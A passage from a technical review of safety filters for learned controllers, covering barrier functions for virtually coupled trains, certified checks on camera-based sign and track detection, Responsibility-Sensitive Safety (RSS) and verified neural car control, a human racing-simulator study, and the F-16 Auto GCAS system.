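| 2 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| 4 | 1.20 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 0.38 |

A follower with no distance to spare must respond to emergency braking by the train ahead with its full service braking, but with five metres to spare it may still accelerate. The square has the same effect as a decay rate α that grows with the spare distance, so the filter corrects very late and depends on frequent updates. Li and colleagues used a time step of 0.02 seconds. With half-second steps, a follower that accelerated at 0.38 m/s² while the train ahead braked would end the step 7.6 metres too close, which uses up most of the margin.

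The follower's acceleration does not appear in the first derivative of h₂, so that function needs the two-step version of the barrier condition. The result is

a ≤ c + 2h₂(w − v) + (w − v + h₂²)².

In each cycle, the filter clips the requested force to the lower of the two limits, within the range that the train can produce.

### What the convoy simulation tested

This design calculates the requested acceleration with a fixed formula that aims to remove any excess gap within five seconds. If the follower is 10 metres further back than necessary and both trains hold the same speed, the formula gives 0.8 m/s². No part of the design learns. A learned controller could make the request instead, but the study did not test one.

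Li and colleagues simulated three identical trains, each 100 metres long and weighing 383 tonnes, as they accelerated, cruised and stopped over 200 seconds. Both gaps between trains stayed above the required minimum and within 15 metres of it. The calculation for each following train took 0.0028 seconds on average, about a seventh of the time step.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not guarantee a permitted command in every situation. For example, under their equations, suppose a follower approaches a stationary train at 2 m/s, with 1.5 metres to spare beyond the margin. It can stop in 1.33 metres with service braking, and it satisfies every condition that defines the filter's safe set. But the limit from h₂ requires braking at 5.9 m/s², and the simulated brakes supply at most 2 m/s², so the filter has no permitted command even though the train can stop safely. The fixed formula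 may rarely lead to such states, but a learned controller could explore them during training. Li and colleagues suggest adding a slack variable, which would restore a permitted command but weaken the guarantee.

The braking figures are also inconsistent. The rule assumes that the train ahead brakes at no more than 1.8 m/s², but the simulation parameters allow every train to brake at 2 m/s². From 50 m/s, the train ahead would stop in 69 metres less at 2 m/s² than at 1.8 m/s². A follower that started at the minimum gap and braked at 1.5 m/s² would then need 59 metres more than it had, even after using the whole margin. In the simulator, the follower could also brake at 2 m/s², which would prevent the collision if it reacted quickly. Safety would then depend on extra braking power that the rule does not mention.

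The rule offers no protection if the train ahead stops abnormally fast, for example because it derails or hits something. If the train ahead stopped instantly, a follower travelling at 50 m/s with a gap of 149 metres and braking at 1.5 m/s² would still be moving at 45 m/s when it hit that train. Keeping an absolute braking distance between the trains would cover this case.

### When radio messages arrive late

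The follower receives the position, speed and acceleration of the train ahead by radio. In a second simulation, Li and colleagues delayed these messages between the first two trains by 0.4 seconds, from 50 to 120 seconds into the journey. The filter braked at once, and the gap eventually grew to nearly 300 metres.

A follower can use old data to keep clear of the train ahead, as long as that train never brakes harder than E. The earliest place where the train ahead could stop is its position plus w²/2E. This place stays fixed while the train brakes at E and moves forward if the train brakes less, so a follower that keeps clear of the place calculated from an old message is also clear of the current one.

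The delay explains only a little of the 300 metres. At 30 m/s, a message that is 0.4 seconds old places the train ahead 12 metres behind its true position. Most of the gap probably comes from the formula that generates the requests. During a delay, it generates no requests to close the gap, only requests for the follower to hold its speed or, if the train ahead is braking, to apply the service brakes. Once the filter had slowed the follower, it therefore received no request to catch up until the delay ended.

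At 30 m/s, a train braking at 1.5 m/s² needs 300 metres to stop. A gap of that size gives no more capacity than moving-block signalling, so a small radio fault could cancel the benefit of virtual coupling for as long as the fault lasts. The test covered one constant delay but not lost messages, wrong positions or delays that vary between messages.

### Learned controllers in a convoy

The clearest evidence that a barrier function protects a learned follower comes from simulated cars. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (2019) is an early study of DDPG combined with a barrier function. The program drove the fourth of five cars in a line. The reward encouraged fuel economy and a gap of three metres, and the barrier function enforced a gap of two metres.

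Without the barrier, DDPG and a second algorithm had collisions in almost all trials, even late in training. With the barrier, both kept a safe distance throughout. DDPG never learned to drive well, with or without the barrier, so the barrier's protection did not depend on successful learning. However, a fixed two-metre gap is a much simpler rule than a relative braking distance, and cars need far less distance to stop than trains do.

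*Synthesis of dynamic modelling framework and optimal control strategy* (Wanli, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a learned train controller with a shield-like set of safe actions. It treats the uncertain behaviour of the train ahead as a game and computes which actions keep the following train safe. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action, then chooses among the safe actions to keep speeds and gaps steady.

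They compared this controller with two others in a simulation of four trains. Q-learning without any safety rule kept the convoy about as steady, while Q-learning under a simpler relative-braking rule kept it less steady. That rule assumes the follower accelerates as hard as it can until it can react, so it forbids some states that are safe if the follower does anything gentler. The game produced a safe set 17.95% larger than the simpler rule's. In this test, the overcautious rule caused the loss of performance, not filtering itself, which fits the theorem about perfect filters.

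Vaquero-Serrano, Borrelli and Felez (2025), in *A learning model predictive control for virtual coupling in railroads*, combine learning and the safety rule in one optimisation. Their controller plans several steps ahead, like a predictive safety filter. At the end of each plan, the speed must be a weighted average of speeds the train reached near the same place on earlier runs. The weights favour runs that went well, so the driving can improve from one run to the next.

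They simulated two trains on a metro line, a regional line and a high-speed line, using published Spanish line and train data. After ten rounds of learning, the controller used less energy than a version without learning in every case, with about the same speeds and travel times. The benefit was greatest on the metro line, where trains speed up and slow down often. Because the travel times were similar, this energy comparison is more convincing than Zhao's.

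The safety claim is weaker. According to the paper's introduction, the method always satisfies its constraints, but those on the relative braking distance and the actual gap contain slack variables, which let the program violate them in return for a penalty. The printed cost function also rewards the follower for approaching the distance it should keep at a standstill. If that distance is 10 metres, closing the gap from 30 to 29 metres lowers the total by 0.39, while each metre of violation adds only 0.1. With these weights, a follower that should stay 30 metres back would reduce its total by moving closer. The simulated gaps did widen as speed rose, but a separate filter with a hard limit would be a better basis for a guarantee.

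Other studies apply the same tools to different tasks. *Safe Optimal Train Formation Control in Virtual Coupling Using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) filters the following train's commands while trains join a convoy. *Virtual coupling enabled trajectory optimization* (2025) uses a multi-agent version of DDPG to train controllers for a group of heavy freight trains, and combines action masking with a collision-avoidance mechanism.

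### One train model for filter and simulator

In many of these studies, the filter predicts the train's motion with the same equations that the simulation uses to move the train. Li and colleagues calculate the permitted force from an equation of motion and then simulate the train with that equation. Vaquero-Serrano and colleagues do the same. The table lists the uncertainties and assumptions in each simulation.

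| Study | Uncertain in the simulation | Same as the filter assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Slope of the track | Limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| Zhao | Random changes to commands | Mass, resistance and braking |
| Li and colleagues | Messages 0.4 seconds old | Resistance and response to commands |
| Vaquero-Serrano and colleagues | Nothing in the train's equations | Mass, resistance and brake response |

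If the simulator uses the same train model as the safety filter, the simulation won't reveal errors in that model. Suppose two trains travel at 20 m/s, 32 metres apart, which is the minimum gap under Li and colleagues' rule, and a fault has cut the follower's braking from 1.5 to 1 m/s². The train ahead makes an emergency stop at 1.8 m/s², and the follower brakes as hard as it can from the same moment. A simulator that still uses 1.5 m/s² for the follower would show the trains stopping 10 metres apart. On the track, the follower would hit the train ahead after nine seconds, travelling 7 m/s faster than it.

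A simulation with no violations therefore does not show how often a real train would break the rule. Simulation can still expose mistakes that do not depend on the model's accuracy, such as a programming error, a control period that is too long or a state with no permitted command. It can also help compare designs. The car study changed only the barrier, so the barrier accounts for the difference between collisions and safe driving in that simulator.

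The effect of a model error depends on what the model leaves out. Wu and colleagues found that most controllers for virtual coupling model only position and speed, which assumes that the brakes respond instantly. They also usually treat the train as one solid body, without forces between its cars. Very few account for the energy stored in rotating wheels and motors. If rotating parts add 5% to the effective mass and the model ignores them, a stop predicted to take 200 metres takes 210.

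Slow brakes can matter more. If the follower's brakes take one second longer to act than those of the train ahead, the follower travels another 50 metres at 50 m/s, which is five times the margin in Li and colleagues' simulation. Vaquero-Serrano and colleagues model the gradual build-up of brake force, but in their simulation it happens exactly as the controller predicts.

Some models are more plainly unrealistic. In Feng and colleagues' simulation of a train on a single hill, the train starts 1,000 metres from the station and, once a second, either accelerates or brakes at 4 m/s². From 20 m/s it would stop on level track in 50 metres, a quarter of the distance the example train needs. Braking that hard through the wheels would require a friction coefficient of about 0.41, twice the lower end of the usual range on dry rail (0.20). The comparison between their fixed and adaptive shields is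 still informative, but the size of the benefit may differ for a train with ordinary brakes.

A stricter test would run the filter on a separate, more detailed simulator and vary the braking rate, brake delay and adhesion beyond the values the filter assumes. *An artificial potential field approach for virtual coupling train control* identifies unequal brakes and changing track conditions as realistic risks for virtual coupling, so its controller supervises the complete braking curve. Terlizzi, Glielmo and Liuzza (2026), in *A Safe and Robust Control System Architecture for Trains Virtual Coupling*, designed a barrier filter to handle uncertain train parameters and late or lost messages. They tested it on a simulator they developed with the Italian railway company.

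Even a detailed simulator needs checking against real trains. Vaquero-Serrano and colleagues cite early physical trials of virtual coupling at up to 60 and 80 km/h. Researchers could use braking records from such trials to measure how much a simulated train differs from a real one at those speeds, and set the filter's margins accordingly.

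## Checks on what a train's camera system reports

In most of the simulations above, the filter had exact values for the train's position and how far it could go. A driverless train may have to get some of this information from cameras, using a neural network to interpret the images. A misread image can make a correct filter act wrongly, just as a wrong speedometer reading can.

Suppose a train is 250 metres from a signal showing stop and needs 200 metres to stop. The camera system wrongly reports that the signal shows proceed, so the filter treats the next signal, a kilometre further on, as the end of the movement authority. The filter lets the train accelerate, and the train runs past the first signal.

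ETCS avoids this mistake by sending the authority to the train electronically. Europe's Rail's *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2025) therefore includes signal reading for areas without ETCS. Obstacles are a problem with or without ETCS. According to *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026), driverless trains have run since the 1970s, but mainly on metros where restricted access and platform doors make it safe to assume that the track is clear.

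A camera system can report something that is not there or miss something that is. Falsely reporting an obstacle or stop signal delays the train, while missing one can cause a collision. With a proceed signal, the false report is the dangerous error. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, the engineer George Pappas says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, whereas safety-critical systems need error rates of about one in a billion.

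### Finding an answer and checking it

An independent monitor could examine the images itself, but it would face the same difficulty as the network. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam. If the monitor brakes for every nearby reflection, it will brake for snowflakes, but if it ignores a small share of them, it may miss a motorcycle. A monitor that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle may be too complicated to verify.

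Certified control relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The main controller can use any algorithm, including a neural network, but it must submit a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that support the action. The sensors sign these readings digitally, so the controller can select readings but not invent them. A small program accepts or rejects the certificate.

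In the snow example, the controller removes the points it classifies as snowflakes and submits the rest. The checker requires three things:

- every remaining point is at least a stopping distance away
- the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane
- no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a fixed limit.

Each point shows that nothing blocked the beam on its way there. Any obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps would have blocked at least one beam, so no such obstacle can be closer than the stopping distance.

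The checker had 32 lines of code, while the controller and its libraries had 2,162. Jackson and colleagues proved the checker correct by hand and tested it on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. When they made the controller wrongly discard the points on the cables, the certificate had a gap and the checker rejected it.

This check catches missed obstacles because the controller has to supply evidence that the path is empty. It does not cover a tall, thin pole that fits between neighbouring points. The gaps also grow with distance, which is a greater problem for trains. A scanner with rows 0.1 degrees apart leaves 35 centimetres between them at 200 metres, and one with rows 2 degrees apart leaves 7 metres.

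### Recognising shunting signs by their angles

KI-LOK, a German research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, applied certified control to signs in a shunting yard, where locomotives move wagons between tracks. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) used YOLOv8, a common neural network for finding objects in images. The network draws a box around each sign and classifies it. A checker then examines the image inside the box with conventional image processing.

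The checker covers three types of sign. Each shows two semicircles, tilted at about 0 degrees for Sh0 (stop), 45 degrees for Sh1 (proceed) and 90 degrees for Wn7 (also safe to pass). The checker looks for two separate shapes with similar areas and angles, both within 18 degrees of the expected tilt, so no single angle can match two types of sign.

For the journal version, *Certified control for train sign classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2025) made about 45,000 test images by pasting signs onto pictures taken from train cabs. The table gives the number of detections for three network sizes.

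| Network | False, no checker | False, with checker | Correct, no checker | Correct, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 17,440 | 1 | 40,563 | 32,902 |
| Small | 3,044 | 1 | 49,052 | 39,843 |
| Medium | 10,135 | 0 | 41,598 | 37,793 |

The checker removed almost every false detection, but also 9% to 19% of the correct ones. The article reports that the nano network's recall (the share of signs found) fell from 0.71 to 0.66, but the counts imply a fall to about 0.58.

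Roßbach and Leuschel point out that the checker addresses only false detections. It has nothing to examine when the network misses a sign, and it creates a new miss whenever it rejects a correct detection. The method also depends on the signs' simple geometry. In the project's final report, *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) consider extending it to other signs and objects unpromising.

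### Five hundred runs through a shunting yard

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues tested how the checker affects a whole journey. They modelled the yard and the train's steering system in the B method, a mathematical language the rail industry has long used to specify software. Leuschel and colleagues had verified on reduced versions of this model that the train avoids dangerous situations if it correctly recognises all signals, points, obstacles and the course of the track. The experiment replaced this assumed perfect recognition with a real YOLOv8 network.

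At each step, the simulator picked a random video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals. The network processed the image, the checker accepted or rejected any detection, and the steering system recalculated how far the train could go. The train then moved forward with a probability of 75%; otherwise, something in the yard changed, such as a signal.

The researchers also wrote a shield that used the known locations of the signals. It ignored detections anywhere else and blocked movement if the camera system found no signal where one should be. They ran each combination 500 times, including a variant in which stop signs bypassed the checker. Each run ended when a dangerous situation arose or the train could go no further. Distances are in the simulator's own units.

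| Shield | Checker applied to | Safe runs | Distance | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | – |
| No | All signs except stop | 100% | 6.1 | 500 | – |
| No | All signs | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| Yes | Nothing | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Yes | All signs except stop | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| Yes | All signs | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |

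With neither the shield nor the checker, every run was safe because the train barely moved. The network soon reported a stop signal that did not exist, and the train stopped before it came within sight of a real one. The shield and the checker each solved this problem, but using both was much less safe than using the shield alone.

Gruteser and colleagues inspected the runs and found the following sequence.

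1. A signal shows proceed. The network reads it correctly and the checker accepts the detection.
2. The shield has been waiting for a signal at this position. It now has one, so it lets the train move.
3. The signal changes back to stop.
4. The network reads the stop signal correctly, but the checker rejects the detection.
5. The steering system receives no new information and drives past the signal.

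Letting stop signs bypass the checker brought the share of safe runs back to 80.4%, which supports this explanation. The remaining difference from 82.8% could be due to chance. The final report says the shield helps compensate for wrongly rejected detections, but with the checker applied to all signs, the shield made no measurable difference to safety (63.0% against 63.2%).

The checker also rejected far more correct detections here than in the test with pasted signs. With the shield on, adding the checker reduced correct detections by 77%, while the distance fell by only 13%. The researchers found that the checker had particular difficulty with stop signs. One reason may be the published rule, which allows the angles of the two semicircles to differ by at most 20%. Angles of 45 and 50 degrees pass but angles of 1 and 2 degrees fail, so the rule is much stricter for an almost level stop sign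 than for a tilted proceed sign.

A safer design would require a certificate only for permission to proceed, and would make that permission expire unless new images kept confirming it. A rejected or missed detection would then stop the train. Frequent stops would leave the train making little progress, so reports need to give distance travelled alongside safety figures. If the distances in the table are averages per run, the shield alone had one dangerous situation for every 1,440 units travelled, and the shield with the checker had one for every 590. The network alone had no dangerous situations, but this is almost no evidence that it is safe, because it covered only 3,200 units in all 500 runs, none of them near a real signal.

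These figures do not predict accident rates on a real railway. The researchers wanted errors to study, so they did not train the network to be as accurate as possible. Signals may also change back to stop in front of a train much more often in the simulation than in practice. And the simulator picks a new image at random at each step, so the network can correct an error at the next step, whereas on a real approach glare or dirt could spoil a whole series of images.

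### Two rails, 1,435 millimetres apart

The safety-systems company CLEARSY and the International Union of Railways (UIC) used certified control to check whether the track ahead is clear. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) presents their proof of concept. A neural network called U-Net traces the path of the track in an image from one camera. A separate safety controller then checks this path against the image from a second camera.

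The controller looks for a rail along each side of the path that the neural network identifies. It also checks that the rails are parallel and 1,435 millimetres apart, the standard gauge, and that the curves and slopes are possible for a railway. It then calculates how far the verified path extends, or reports zero if the check fails. The network was trained on only 650 images from a train simulation game and was about 90% accurate. If it identifies a wrong path, the controller is supposed to reject it, so the error should only shorten the reported distance.

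For safety, the reported distance must never exceed the length of track that is actually clear. Henon divides this requirement into four claims: a path that passes the check is really clear, the distance formulas are right, the code implements them correctly, and the hardware runs the code reliably. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes ongoing work to develop the controller with the B method. Proofs made with this method can support the claim about the code, but they can't establish that the path is really clear, because that claim is about the physical world.

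Henon argues that only a clear track can look like two parallel lines at the right spacing in front of the train. This argument holds up well for large obstacles, because a car across the track hides the rails, so the verified path ends at the car even if the network failed to detect it. The argument is weaker for people, because someone can stand on the track without hiding either rail.

Suppose the camera is 3 metres above the centre of a straight, level track, and a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide stands midway between the rails. Every line of sight from the camera to a rail passes beside the person or over their head, so both rails remain visible along their whole length. If the camera were half a metre to one side, the person would hide part of one rail, but the gap would begin well beyond them. With the person 100 metres ahead, it would begin at 162 metres, so the controller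 would report 62 metres too much clear track.

The rules as Henon describes them can therefore catch an obstacle that the network missed only if the obstacle hides a rail in the right place. To catch other missed obstacles, the certificate would have to cover the whole space the train will pass through, as the LiDAR certificate does for a car's lane. Henon says that the proof of concept is not a product and that a real system would combine several types of sensor.

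CLEARSY also has a radar system that scans a section of track and compares the result with a reference image. The system reports the section as occupied if anything looks abnormal, so it does not have to recognise the obstacle.

### Allowing for several possible readings

Another way to deal with missed detections is to make the camera system report its uncertainty. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, the method Kwon and colleagues used to set safety margins. It turns a network's single answer into a set of possible states, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. For example, if an image might show either a stop or a proceed signal, a train would have to prepare to stop.

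The designer chooses how often the set must contain the true state. At 99%, a system that processes ten images per second would produce a set without the true state once every ten seconds on average. The guarantee may also fail in weather that the calibration images did not cover. If the set contains states that need different actions, the shield may have no action left to permit. Scarbro and colleagues suggest ending automatic control in that case. In their case study of an aircraft taxiing by camera, unsafe states were less likely with this shield than with one that assumed perfect perception.

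Several networks could also process the same scene. Leuschel and colleagues cite the HiDyVe project, which showed that the combined error rate can meet the railway standard if the networks' errors are independent. Three networks that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would then all miss the same obstacle only once in a billion. But fog could make all three fail together, in which case their errors would not be independent.

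### Towards driverless trains

The German project safe.trAIn studied obstacle detection for a driverless regional train. According to *safe train*, a page from the German standards institute DIN, the project developed the system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) lists 22 ways that using AI could undermine safety and matches most of them with tests or reviews that could show the problem is under control.

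The project could not show this for four of them:

- differences between synthetic and real training images
- unreliable performance in rare situations
- uncertainty in the network's output
- changes in operating conditions after training.

These gaps also affect the checkers described above. KI-LOK tested its sign rules on generated images, and the CLEARSY study trained its network on images from a game. A correct checker can make some of the network's errors harmless, but someone still has to show that the checker's rules work on real images.

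The AutomatedTrain project is equipping two prototype trains for driverless shunting. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German rail digitalisation programme, the trains carry no passengers, run at no more than 40 km/h and remain under full ETCS supervision. The object detection therefore does not have to prevent collisions with other trains. The low speed also keeps the stopping distance short, since a train braking at 1 m/s² needs only 62 metres to stop from 40 km/h. The project planned to present its results at the InnoTrans trade fair in 2026.

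## Tests on cars, robots and aircraft

Most of the learned train controllers described so far have run only in simulation. For cars, the evidence on safety filters comes from proofs, simulations and a large trial with human drivers on a racing simulator. For robots, it comes from small laboratory tests. Military aircraft have used one filter in daily service since 2014.

### A following distance for cars

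Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. A self-driving car's planner proposes a manoeuvre, and RSS checks whether the car would keep a safe distance from the vehicles around it. For a car following another in the same lane, the gap must be at least

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B.

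The follower travels at v and the leader at w. The follower may take ρ seconds to respond, accelerating at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The leader may brake at up to B. If the calculated gap is negative, the required gap is zero.

The first three terms match the rule that Platzer and Quesel proved for trains, with the response time in place of the control period. The last term subtracts the leader's braking distance, as virtual coupling does. The result depends heavily on the assumed values. The table shows the gap for two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), starting from a response time of 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s².

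| Assumption | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 103 |
| Follower responds in 0.5 seconds | 79 |
| Leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 84 |
| Follower can always brake at 6 m/s² | 60 |

A gap of 60 metres is two seconds of travel at this speed, and 103 metres is more than three. On a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long. If another car cuts in and makes the gap too short, RSS requires the follower to brake until the gap is long enough again. RSS has separate rules for sideways distance, right of way and blocked views.

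The word "responsibility" refers to blame for a collision. A car that obeys the rules can still be hit by one that does not, but it will not have caused the collision. If every car obeyed the rules, and the assumptions about braking and response times held, no cars would collide.

Mobileye uses RSS in its self-driving system. In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published a related standard, IEEE 2846, on the assumptions about other road users that such models should use. Neither Mobileye's use of RSS nor the standard provides a comparison of collisions with and without RSS, so neither shows that it improves safety.

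### A neural highway controller that passed its tests

ShieldNN (2020), an early safety filter for learned car controllers, was itself a neural network. Its designers derived it from a barrier function for a simplified model of a car and tested it in a driving simulator.

More recently, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a following rule for a car on a single lane and used it to examine a neural controller. The car's braking and reaction time may vary within fixed bounds. The rule relies only on the weakest guaranteed braking b, even when the brakes are currently delivering more, and it allows for the leader braking as hard as it can, at B. If the car would still be moving at the end of a control period of T seconds, the rule permits an acceleration a when the free distance between the cars is more than

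v²/2b − w²/2B + (1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2).

Multiplying this out gives the RSS formula with T as the response time, except that a is the command under consideration instead of the worst possible one. With the starting values above and T = 1 second, the car needs a gap of 103 metres to accelerate at 2 m/s², 86 metres to hold its speed and 71 metres to brake at 2 m/s². With full guaranteed braking it needs 56 metres, which is the edge of the safe set.

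A separate proof covers a car coming up from behind. The fallback is then to accelerate, and the proof relies on both cars having the same top speed. Each proof involves only one other car, so neither covers a car with vehicles close both in front and behind.

Prebet and colleagues wanted to check a controller that came with a public highway simulator, but its commands did not match the written specification. The "brake" command only lowered the target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond by speeding up to 15 m/s. The researchers therefore trained a new network that chose directly between braking, holding speed and accelerating.

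They then used a verification program to search for every state in which the car could still stay safe but the network chose a command that the rule forbids. After 3.6 hours, the program had found 14,917 regions of such states. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. Simulations in which the leader made an emergency stop produced 3,593 crashes.

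The training explains much of this. The simulated traffic rarely braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond. It also trained with full braking power, although the specification allows weaker brakes.

The researchers tested the filters in 1,000 simulations that began in the safe set, with the leader braking hard and the follower having only its guaranteed braking. Without a filter, the follower crashed in 996 of them. It never crashed with a monitor that replaced forbidden commands with braking, or with a shield that chose the permitted command that the network ranked highest. Both filters also raised the average reward from 5.4 to 16.5. The driving differed slightly, because the shield held the follower's speed in 6.3% of time steps and the monitor never did.

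The researchers had to relax the shield for this simulator. The original shield was meant to check commands only while the cars moved as the proof's model predicts, but the simulator departed from the model so often that the shield would have been inactive most of the time. The relaxed version checked only whether the car was in the safe set. The monitor was an ordinary program rather than the verified machine code that VeriPhy can produce.

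Prebet and colleagues then trained a second, smaller network with more emergency stops and more starting points in the safe set. They also simplified the task by fixing the braking rate at 5 m/s². This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a leader that braked hard. The verification program still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from them produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking leader.

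The program searched for bad starting states, so these counts are not accident rates. They show that 1,000 clean runs can provide little evidence of how a network behaves in states those runs did not cover.

In 221 of the second network's crashes, the car would have crashed even if it had braked fully, which seemed to contradict the proof. The cause was the simulator, which moves cars in small time steps and accumulates errors. With finer steps, full braking prevented these crashes, although the network's own choice still led to a crash in almost all cases.

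### Racing drivers with a filter

In the highway study, the controller was a program and no one drove a real car. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a filter changes a person's commands. Its 83 participants raced on a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The simulator did not move, so drivers could see and steer the car but could not feel it brake or slide.

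The researchers had no equations for the simulated car. Over more than three weeks, a neural network learned to estimate Q(x, u), the smallest safety margin that would ever occur if the car in state x applied command u and then the safest commands afterwards. The margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller. V(x) is the highest value of Q that any command can achieve. The filter permits a command if

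Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7V(x).

This works like a barrier function and lets V fall by at most 30% per step. At 30 steps per second, V could fall to 3% of its starting value in a third of a second. The equivalent barrier-function decay rate α is about 11 per second, so the filter lets a driver get very close to the limit.

The filter checks 2,000 commands on a straight line between the driver's input and a learned fallback's command, and applies the permitted one closest to the driver's input. Oh and colleagues first searched the whole range of commands, but errors in the network's estimates meant the car was not safe enough. A theoretical guarantee would require those estimates to be valid, which the study did not try to show.

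For comparison, a switching filter did not intervene until V reached zero, then gave the fallback full control. Both filters used the same network, so they differed only in how they intervened. Twenty-nine people drove with each filter and 25 drove with none. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes under their group's condition, then five more minutes without help. The researchers told all three groups that they might receive AI assistance in the middle session, so that believing they had help would not favour one group.

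Drivers with the gentler filter had almost no failures, and they left the track significantly less often than drivers without a filter. Collisions with the other car did not fall significantly. The researchers had not trained the network against an opponent that tried to cause collisions, because a filter designed for such an opponent would make overtaking impossible. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

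The two filters did feel different to drivers. The gentler filter intervened during 30.3% of driving time and the switching filter during 19.7%, but the gentler filter changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305, where each control runs from −1 to 1). Drivers with the gentler filter reported significantly more control and a smoother drive, and the simulated car's motion was also less jerky. Comparing the filters only by how often they intervened would have favoured the switching filter, which drivers liked less.

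Oh and colleagues also conclude that the gentler filter does not reduce the sense of control compared with driving unaided. The evidence for this is weaker, because drivers without a filter gave the highest average scores for control and smoothness. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

Drivers may also have come to rely on the filters. In the last session, without assistance, average lap times got slower in both groups that had used a filter, while the other group continued to improve. These differences were not significant either. If the effect is real, it would matter most to a driver who has to take over when the filter stops working.

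### How much a few robot trials can show

Researchers can usually run only a few trials on a physical robot. In the drone study described earlier, each controller flew five times with its filter. If a system works in all of n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
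| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% |

The last row corresponds to the FRA's limit on freight train overruns. No laboratory will fly a drone 600,000 times to test a filter, and the trial conditions would also have to resemble those in which the machine is used.

Tests on laboratory hardware are better for finding mistakes in a filter's model, such as the drone filter's insufficient allowance for error. One trial may be enough to reveal such a mistake.

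A fallback also has to suit the machine. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles and aircraft that take off vertically can come to rest somewhere safe. A drone can hover until its battery runs down. A humanoid robot in mid-stride has to keep balancing, because switching off its motors would make it fall.

### An aircraft that pulls itself up

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling at a safe height as its fallback. This works as long as the aircraft can reach the circle. A jet diving towards the ground has to pull out of the dive first.

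Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. Such crashes cause 75% of deaths in F-16 fighters, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a switching filter for this situation, with the pilot as the controller. It predicts the aircraft's path and takes over only when recovery is about to become impossible. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot.

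A simple calculation shows how much height this takes. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the pull, leaving roughly 4 g to bend the path upwards. At a constant speed v, an aircraft diving at an angle θ below the horizontal therefore loses about

v²(1 − cos θ)/4g

before it flies level, where g is 9.8 m/s². At 200 m/s, that is 137 metres from a 30-degree dive and 510 metres from a 60-degree dive. If the aircraft needs a second to roll its wings level first, it loses another 173 metres in the steeper dive. As with a train's stopping distance, doubling the speed multiplies the height lost in the pull-up by four.

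Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS acted at about the time of the third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

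### Avoiding false alarms

Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which does not help an unconscious pilot. The warnings also often came too early. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, pilots learned to ignore them or switched the systems off, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change.

Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and it cannot prevent a collision while it is off. Its designers therefore ranked avoiding collisions third among its priorities, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot, according to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015).

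The designers of Auto GCAS had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. These flights gave the designers a nuisance budget, the interval in which Auto GCAS has to act. It runs from the moment when pilots would accept an automatic recovery to the last moment when a hard pull-up would clear the ground.

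Time was a better measure of nuisance than height above the ground, which earlier designers had used. Lyons and colleagues report that one equation for the acceptable time could serve all aircraft, because the pull-up calculation already accounts for how each aircraft handles.

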